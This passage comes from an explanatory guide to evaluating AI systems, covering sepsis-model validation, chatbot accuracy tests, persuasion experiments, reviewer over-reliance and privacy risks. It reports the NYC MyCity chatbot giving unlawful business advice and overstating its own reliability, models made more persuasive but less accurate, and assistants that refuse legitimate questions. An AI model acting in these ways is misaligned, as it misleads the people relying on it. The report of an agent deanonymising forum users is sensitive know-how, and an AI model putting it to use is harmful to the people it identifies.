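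Medical researchers usually report a model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

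A model may also have learned to recognize details of the hospital instead of the patient's condition. One model for finding hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex and similar traits, as well as hospital details such as the scanner model, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model is therefore unlikely to reach 0.78 at a hospital with different scanners.

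A model that ranks patients well can still give the wrong probabilities. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died, although its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, had not systematically worsened. A surgeon who used it to decide whom to operate on would have turned away patients whose real risk was much lower than predicted. Statisticians call the match between predicted and actual rates calibration, and an assessor has to check it separately from the ranking.

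### The first Epic sepsis model

The performance a developer reports for a model can be far from what a hospital measures, as happened with a model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scored every hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

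Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on their own hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. The sample had 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

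The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity (true positive rate) was 33%. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, which meant staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Doctors had also already recognised most of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly. The hospital therefore had to deal with 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

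Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores calculated after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

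A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital showed the timing problem more clearly. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the entire stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

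### What later studies found

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its results still varied considerably between sites. To compare them, the researchers chose the alert level that would catch 60% of cases at each site.

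| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who had sepsis) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case that occurred within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A hospital can't simply copy another's alert level. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases with an alert level of 14. Emory's level of 37 would have raised fewer alerts there but caught fewer cases. The 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total (0.6 × 70%).

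MetroHealth had the best AUROC but only the third-best precision, because sepsis was rare there. Out of 10,000 visits, 180 involved sepsis, and the model caught 108 of them. It also wrongly flagged 393 of the other 9,820 visits, or about 4%. If sepsis had been as common as in Oregon, the same error rates would have produced 384 correct flags and 374 wrong ones, for a precision of about 51%. A developer that quotes precision from a hospital with many sepsis cases will therefore overstate the precision that a hospital with fewer cases can expect.

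The model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital group (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The same scores had AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions. The mix of patients also affected the AUROC. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, it was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most of them were easy to rank as low-risk.

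Evaluators also choose whether to count patients or alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested a sepsis model on 31,951 stays at a Boston-area hospital group that had not adjusted the model to its patients. In the analysis by patient, a single high score in the eight hours before sepsis counted as a success. The AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for each true one. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

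Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been useful. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

The newer studies show that Epic improved the model, but none of the three measured whether it saves lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

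### Testing a model on local data

Local validation means testing a model on the people it will be used on, with local records and the local definition of a correct result. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* describes a sensible order for hospitals. They test the model on old records, then on more recent local ones. Next, they run it silently, so that it scores real patients but nobody acts on the scores. Doctors start to use it only after this silent trial, which can reveal practical faults, such as a laboratory result that arrives too late for the model to use. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists on how to run a silent trial.

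The benefits office could follow the same order. It would need claims whose true status it knows, including some the model did not flag. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller category. About 4% of the office's claims contain errors, so it would need to check 2,500 to 5,000 claims at random. Its investigators cannot check that many in a year, but the random checks that the model replaced might supply enough old cases.

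The assessor should then hide from the model any information added to the file after the decision. If the records include a note that an investigator requested bank statements, the model may appear to predict an error that the investigator already suspected. The assessor also needs to choose the cut-off from local results and count the false flags each investigator would face in a week.

In 2024, 82% of US hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating at least some of their models for accuracy. This is encouraging, but such evaluations can vary greatly in value, as the history of the sepsis model shows.

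### Testing a chatbot with real questions

Generative systems need a different test because they can produce any number of answers, most of which nobody has labelled right or wrong. To test its email assistant, the office could start with a random sample of the emails it received last year, with personal details removed. Questions that staff invent tend to be clearer than real ones, which may have spelling mistakes, leave out facts or make false assumptions.

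A random sample will include few of the questions that matter most. If 2% of emails ask about appeal deadlines, a sample of 500 will contain about 10. Even if the assistant got all 10 right, its true error rate on deadlines could be as high as 26%. The office should test 300 deadline questions separately, so that a perfect result would lower that upper bound to about 1%. When it calculates the overall error rate, it should weight these questions at 2%, their actual share of emails.

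Next, someone who knows the rules writes down what a correct answer must contain, with the official source and its date. The graders check each statement in the assistant's answer against that source and record whether the source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They also record whether the answer leaves out something essential and whether each link leads to a page that supports the claim beside it. Two people should grade some of the same answers independently to show how much the results depend on the grader. The office should also ask each question several times, because the assistant's answers may vary. User ratings are a poor substitute for grading, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed.

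Errors differ greatly in their consequences. Suppose the office gives a weight of 1 to a minor error, such as wrong opening hours, and 50 to a serious one, such as a wrong appeal deadline. It compares two assistants on the same 500 questions.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 20 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 456 | 291 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 9 |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 5% | 3% |
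| Serious errors | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted errors | 23 + 50 = 73 | 5 + 200 = 205 |

Assistant Y makes fewer mistakes than Assistant X, but its mistakes are more serious, and it refuses 40% of the questions. A report that gave only the error rate would make Y look like the better product. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the office should publish them and check whether different weights would change its choice. In this example, X stays ahead as long as a serious error counts at least six times as much as a minor one.

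Refusals should have their own row because they can be good or bad. An assistant is often right to pass a difficult question to a clerk, but if it refuses to say when the office opens, the claimant has to find out elsewhere. If the office counted every refusal as correct, an assistant that answered nothing would get a perfect score.

### AI assistants and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a large test of this kind with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. One question, DW reports, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Journalists graded more than 3,000 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

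Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that, of 2,709 responses from free versions of AI assistants, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had some issue. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, at 31%, while about 20% of responses had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

The 45% of answers with a significant issue can include true ones that credit the wrong newspaper. Such an error matters to the newspaper and to readers who want to check the claim, but it is a different harm from a false statement. The overall figure also hides a large difference between products. ASIS International reports that 72% of Gemini's responses had significant sourcing issues, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave a quarter of the responses, those three averaged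 about 17%.

The participating broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. But they are well placed to know whether an assistant has misreported one of their own stories, and they published their criteria. A companion toolkit from the EBU lists the kinds of error in detail, with separate entries for refusing legitimate questions, giving answers that change too much with the wording of the question, and using an overconfident tone.

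The assistants were already improving. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, and ASIS International gives a comparable figure of 37% for the later study. All these results come from the free products of 2025, which have since changed considerably. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. An organisation considering an assistant now should repeat the method with its own questions instead of relying on the 45% figure.

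### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of its MyCity digital services project. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to provide trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, the investigative news outlet The Markup and its partner THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law.

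New York City's AI chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Neither is legal in the city. The chatbot also said that landlords did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Such discrimination has been illegal there since 2008, with some exceptions, according to Quartz.

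The chatbot's answers were still unreliable days after the report came out. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes how the chatbot answered questions from the Associated Press. The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve customers cheese that a rat had bitten if it assessed the damage and told them about it.

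The reporters had asked ordinary questions, and the chatbot gave false answers even though it had official source material. The people at risk included waiters and tenants who might never have used the chatbot.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and argued that finding problems in public use was the normal way to improve new technology. A city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers. That may well be true, but it doesn't give an error rate, and neither do the reporters' examples, since the reporters chose the topics. Grading the chatbot's answers to a sample of businesses' questions would have given one, and the city could have done this before the launch with questions from calls to its existing services.

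The city first responded with a stronger disclaimer, which told users to check every answer against the links and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice. The disclaimer also undermined the purpose of the service, because a business owner who has to read the official page saves little time by asking a chatbot first.

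Over the following months, the city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, more than two years after the launch, the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test" had ended.

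A narrower design might have avoided much of this. Offenhartz reports that Los Angeles used chatbots with carefully selected content and no large language model. Such a system can answer fewer questions, but staff can read every answer before the public sees it.

### Deliberate deception

Accuracy tests are of little help when the user wants the output to be false. An assessor can begin by testing which deceptive requests the system will fulfil. For the benefits office's model, these might include a fake letter from the office, an invented news story about benefit cuts, and fifty false reviews of a local landlord. The requests should be plain and free of tricks, because many people who want to deceive others have no special skills. The test should also include legitimate requests that look similar, such as a sample scam letter for a fraud-awareness course, because a model that refuses those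 as well is not distinguishing deception from legitimate use.

A refusal only shows that this model won't help. The same person might get the letter from another model or write it without one, so the assessor should ask how much the system improves speed, cost or quality.

Researchers can also measure how persuasive a model is. They ask participants for their opinion on an issue, then randomly assign some to talk with a model that argues for one side and the others to have an unrelated conversation. Afterwards they ask everyone again. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average opinions estimates the effect of the argument. A follow-up survey some weeks later shows how much of the effect lasts.

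Small effects require large experiments. Suppose opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450

A company that tried its model on 50 employees and saw no effect would have learned very little.

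*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used large experiments to compare ways of making models more persuasive. Training a model for persuasion and changing its instructions helped more than making it larger or giving it personal details about the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An assessor therefore has to test the system with the deployer's training and instructions, and should check the accuracy of its claims in the same experiment, because persuading people with accurate facts may be acceptable.

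Labels that identify AI-made content are another safeguard, and an assessor can test whether they survive cropping, compression and a screenshot, and whether viewers notice and understand them. If software adds the labels by detecting AI content, its mistakes matter too. Suppose 1% of 100,000 uploaded pictures are AI-made, and the detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It will correctly label 900 pictures and wrongly label 1,980, so most of the labels will discredit real pictures.

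### Spread, belief and elections

No test before release can establish how far a falsehood will spread or how many people will believe it. That depends on who shares it, how platforms rank it, whether journalists correct it, and what people already thought. DW quotes a warning that the errors in the EBU study endanger public trust and could deter people from taking part in democracy. The warning may be right, but the study's grades for the assistants' answers can't confirm it. That would require measuring trust among people who use the assistants and people who don't.

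The same gap exists between persuasion experiments and elections. Suppose a conversation with a model changes the vote of 3 in 100 participants, and half of the effect fades before election day. If 2% of voters have such a conversation, the change is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0003 of the vote, or 1,500 votes in an electorate of 5 million. An effect that looks alarming in an experiment may therefore be too small to decide an election unless it is very close. Participants are also paid to concentrate on the conversation, whereas most voters can leave it at any time.

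The result depends heavily on how many voters use the assistant. If half of all voters talked to an assistant with the same bias, the calculation would give 37,500 votes. A slight bias in a widely used assistant could therefore matter more than a convincing fake video that few people see.

### When a human check fails

Organisations often respond to concerns about false output by promising that a person will check it, but these checks can fail. Staff who see many false alarms, such as 24 false sepsis alerts for each true one, may start to ignore the true ones. When the output is mostly correct, staff may stop looking for mistakes and approve whatever the system produces, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias.

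Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. If 2% of the assistant's drafts are wrong and a clerk reads 40 a day, the clerk will see fewer than one wrong draft a day on average, so careful reading will usually seem like wasted effort. A wrong draft may also be as fluent as a correct one, so the clerk sees no reason to check it against the rule book.

Over-reliance makes the usual calculation for two safeguards unreliable, because that calculation assumes their errors are independent. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and investigators who work without it are wrong in 15%. On that assumption, both would be wrong in 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of cases. But if investigators accept a wrong score 40% of the time, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of cases. The human check still catches 60% of the model's errors, but nearly three times as many get through as the office expected.

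The office can measure over-reliance before launch. It gives investigators old claims whose true status it knows, shows a score on only some of them, and deliberately makes some of those scores wrong. It randomly assigns which version of each claim an investigator sees. Over-reliance is the investigators' error rate with a wrong score minus their error rate with no score, which in this example is 40% − 15% = 25 percentage points. Investigators should work at their normal pace, because people who know they are being tested may read more carefully. The office could then try a remedy, such as making investigators record their own view before they see the score, and run the test again.

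Human reviewers may also disagree about the right answer. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, and all seven agreed on only 52. An organisation that tests a system against one person's judgment would count some of that person's mistakes as the system's.

A system's influence on its reviewers can distort the evidence about its accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis partly on the basis of orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. A false alert could then count as correct. At their four sites, the share of patients with recorded sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that the distortion was small. But doctors there had already been receiving alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show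 how much the alerts themselves had changed what doctors did. A silent trial avoids the problem because no one sees the scores until the outcomes are recorded.

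## Privacy

An accurate output can also do harm if it reveals something that a person had good reason to keep from whoever receives it. Suppose the hiring tool infers from an applicant's CV and cover letter that she is probably pregnant, and shows this to the recruiter. A security test would find nothing wrong, because the tool is working normally. If a thief instead copied the 10,000 applicants' files from the employer's database, that would be a breach, and a security test of confidentiality might have found the weak point.

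The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asks organisations to assess these risks separately. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), which the board adopted for public consultation, describes risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed". It groups software bugs, misdirected emails and attacks separately because they involve something not going as planned.

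Some chatbots pass on private text by design. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that four chatbots used Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets a website's owner replay what visitors saw and did. Three of the four (Genspark, SeaArt and Chaton) sent it the text of conversations in readable form. Conversations with chatbots often contain sensitive information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, though this figure is approximate because software classified them.

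### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) offers a way to explain what is wrong in such cases. It argues that information should move in ways that suit the setting it came from, so privacy does not mean secrecy. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, gives the example of a patient who shares health details with the emergency services in confidence. The services would violate the patient's privacy if they passed those details to the patient's employer.

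To judge a flow of information, an assessor has to specify five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what conditions it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, argue that many defences of data collection mention only the type. OpenAI and the face recognition company Clearview AI, for instance, have defended their practices by saying they collect "publicly available" data. That defence leaves out who receives the data and on what conditions. Someone who posts a holiday photo for friends has not agreed to help a company identify strangers.

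The table applies the theory to the main kinds of privacy failure that need no intruder.

| Failure | Example in hiring | What is wrong with the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Collection without a lawful basis, such as consent or a legal duty | The software company copies CVs from a careers website to train its model | People posted the CVs for recruiters, not for training |
| Reuse for a new purpose | The employer sends adverts to rejected applicants | The applicants gave their addresses only to hear about a job |
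| Training data repeated in output | The tool completes a sentence with a past applicant's phone number | A stranger receives the number |
| Inference of an undisclosed trait | The tool deduces that an applicant is pregnant | The recruiter receives a type of information she withheld |
| False statement about a named person | The tool's summary says that an applicant was dismissed for theft | The recruiter receives an invention as if it came from the file |
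| Publication by mistake | An applicant shares a practice interview with a friend, and it appears in a search engine | Everyone can read what was meant for one person |

The theory is least suited to false statements. It can be appropriate to give a recruiter a summary of someone's career, so if the summary is false, the only fault is the inaccuracy. The EDPB lists inaccuracy as a separate threat, and assessors should too.

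The theory also cannot settle every dispute. Existing norms may be bad, and new technology may create flows that no norm covers. Engelmann and Nissenbaum therefore ask whether a flow supports the purposes and values of its setting, but people disagree about those too. An employer might say a pregnancy matters for planning, while an applicant would reply that hiring should depend on ability. With the five questions, they can at least identify exactly what they disagree about.

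### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If the employer in the hiring example is in the EU, it is the controller, even though another company built the tool.

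The GDPR lists three cases in which a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is compulsory: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The hiring tool falls under the first case because it scores 10,000 people and recruiters may never open the 8,000 applications it leaves out, so the employer needs a DPIA.

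In the description, the employer lists the data, their sources, everyone who receives them, and when it will delete them. This should reveal whether the software company keeps copies of the CVs to train its next model, which a recruiter who uses the ranking screen every day might not know.

**Necessity and proportionality.** A use of data is necessary only if it works and a less intrusive method would not. If the employer mainly needs to know who has a lorry licence, it can ask. Proportionality is a further test that compares the benefit with the intrusion. Suppose the tool could find 20 more qualified people a year by reading applicants' social media posts, and no other method could find them. The employer would have to search the private lives of 10,000 people, or 500 for each extra person found. The search might be necessary to find them, but it would be hard to call proportionate.

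The employer estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm to applicants, rather than to itself. These harms might include a pregnancy inferred from a cover letter, a recruiter looking up a neighbour's file, and a low score that counts against someone at every other employer using the same tool. The EDPB notes that a very severe harm may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely.

**Measures.** For each risk, the employer records what it will do, such as banning the software company from reusing CVs. The EDPB's template distinguishes between measures that are planned, partly in place and fully working, because a planned measure, such as deleting old files, doesn't protect anyone until it is carried out. The employer must also seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of applicants or their representatives where appropriate.

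The EDPB lists four possible outcomes of the assessment: abandon the plan, consult the regulator, proceed, or proceed with conditions. If the employer cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can extend this by six weeks. An employer that wants to use the tool in September should therefore consult the regulator by late May. It should do so earlier if the regulator is likely to need more information, because the regulator can suspend the deadline while it waits. If the risk changes later, the employer must check whether its practice still matches the assessment.

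The weakness of this procedure is that the organisation assesses itself. The employer can avoid the consultation and the delay by rating a remaining risk "medium" instead of "high", and applicants may never see the document. A DPIA is more convincing when it includes measurements that others could repeat.

### Measuring memorisation

Memorisation occurs when a model retains parts of its training data and can later reproduce them. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues the text word for word. With this method, GPT-J, an older open model, produced the right email address 16% of the time on average, and about 4% of the phone numbers it generated were correct, according to *Private Memorization Editing* (2025).

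Output that matches training text does not prove memorisation, because a model can guess predictable text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 with 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended.

| Length of the continuation | Reproduced from the training data | False-positive rate from newer passages |
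|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens (1.84 / 7.54) could be guessing. At 50 tokens, guessing explains almost none of it. The same comparison would help the software company. Suppose its tool correctly completes the email addresses of 30 out of 1,000 past applicants in its training data, and 25 out of 1,000 people who are not in that data. Most of the 30 are then probably guesses based on names, and only about 5 suggest memorisation.

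A model may also have memorised text that nobody is likely to extract. If a text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a single attempt, someone who made 100,000 independent attempts would have only a 63% chance of seeing it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that the model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was at least 95% likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. An assessor should report both figures, since the first indicates what the model retains and the second what a determined person could realistically extract.

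Developers sometimes publish their own tests. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google saw no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised, so the rate was too low for the test to detect, but not necessarily zero. The result also does not cover models that customers train further on their own files. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that such models can memorise personal details that are irrelevant to their task, and that how often a detail appears is a poor guide to whether a model memorises it. The software company therefore can't assume that an address is safe just because it appears in only one CV.

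### Inferring traits and identities

A model can reveal facts that were never in its training data by deducing them from the text it is given. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, income, location and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One user had mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 deduced that the person lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

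The researchers labelled the traits themselves by reading the profiles, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers rather than with verified facts. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal these traits. The result still showed that a task that once took a skilled person hours had become cheap enough to repeat for thousands of people.

By 2026, researchers were using AI to identify people by name, not only to guess their traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published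 with some details removed, though the researchers could not fully verify those matches.

People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, so the 67% is probably too high for people who are. Results also varied widely with the task. When Lermen and colleagues required 99% of matches to be correct, a related method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums. Even so, an employer that removed names from old job applications before giving them to a research team could not safely call them anonymous, because a CV contains far more clues than most forum profiles.

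Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn against the opposite mistake of believing that AI can infer anything from anything. They discuss a model that predicted people's political party from their faces with 72% accuracy, and question whether this shows the model learned anything meaningful about political belief. They argue that many developers stretch the definition of a complex trait to fit whatever data they have. This criticism applies less to the work of Lermen and colleagues, because a name is either right or wrong.

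Weak inferences can harm people too. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 applicants have an illness, and the tool detects it in 85% of them but wrongly infers it in 15% of everyone else. It would expose the illness of 170 people and falsely attribute it to another 1,470. The employer should therefore test whether the tool produces such inferences and block them, accurate or not.

### Shared ChatGPT conversations

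In the summer of 2025, private conversations with ChatGPT became public although no one had attacked OpenAI. Users could press "Share" to create a link to a conversation, for example to send to a friend. They could then tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". According to a news report quoted in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025), a warning about search engines appeared underneath in smaller, lighter text.

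The magazine Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations through Google. Some described addiction, physical abuse or serious mental illness, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* ChatGPT did not show the users' names, but some had included details that could identify them. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 4,500 conversations appeared in Google's results.

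OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear", and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, pointed out that everyone affected had ticked the box. But the company soon removed the option, and Stuckey said it had created too many chances for people to share things by accident. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* reports that OpenAI described the feature as a "short-lived experiment" meant to help people find useful conversations. After OpenAI withdrew it, the conversations disappeared from Google's results while some still appeared in Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to a PCMag report quoted in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*.

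OpenAI had a reasonable defence, since users had to take two deliberate steps to publish a conversation and were shown a warning. But a user could tick the box without understanding it, and might have taken "discoverable" to mean that a friend with the link could open the conversation. Nobody seems to have measured how many users misunderstood, though some conversations had content that users are unlikely to have wanted strangers to read.

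OpenAI could have checked this before launch by asking people to share a conversation with a friend, then asking them who else they thought could find it. If 100,000 people ticked the box and 5% of them misunderstood it, 5,000 would publish something by mistake. Developers should now be able to foresee this kind of failure, because it has happened with other companies' products. Fortune found conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok in Google's results a few weeks later. In July 2026, *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (Axios, 2026) reported that apps and other tools people had made with Anthropic's Claude and shared were appearing there too.

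### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to collect less data. If an employer never asks for a date of birth, nobody can leak or reuse it. However, some of the omitted data would have been useful, including for discrimination tests.

Deletion limits how long data can cause harm, but it also destroys evidence. An employer that deletes rejected applications after a month could not investigate a complaint made in the third month. Deleting a CV from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it. To be sure of removing that, the developer may have to retrain the model without the CV.

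Filters remove names, addresses and similar details before training or use. They cost little to run, but they miss indirect clues. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many traits from text anonymised by commercial software, partly by using regional phrases. A stricter filter would remove more of these clues, but also some of the experience that recruiters need to see.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that the trained model would be almost as likely to turn out the same way if any one record had been missing from the training data. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in a single record. For every set S of possible results:

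Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probabilities, so a smaller ε gives more privacy, while δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant's record was in the training data, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. This is 62% for ε = 0.5, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8. At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out very little, although real attacks may achieve much less than the limit. To meet the guarantee, developers cap the influence of each example during training and add random noise.

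*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a small language model that Google trained with this method, using an ε of at most 2. The team tested about a million samples of training data and detected no memorisation. But the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If someone's details appear in three sequences, the ε for that person can be as high as 6, which raises the 88% limit to 99.8%.

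The privacy guarantee also made the model less useful. It scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Google model without the guarantee, and its overall performance resembled that of models about five years older. The Google model was newer in other ways too, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

Training with differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J further on recent Wikipedia articles, asked it to write about the same topics, and checked its claims automatically. For articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The figure before this training was 32.9%, so training at ε = 8 brought no measurable gain. When the researchers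 averaged by topic, the drop at ε = 16 could be chance, but human graders also found more unsupported claims at that setting. If the benefits office trained its email assistant this way on old correspondence, it should repeat its accuracy tests afterwards.

Differential privacy also protects only the training data, so it would not stop the hiring tool from inferring a pregnancy from the CV it is processing.

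### Sensitive data for bias tests

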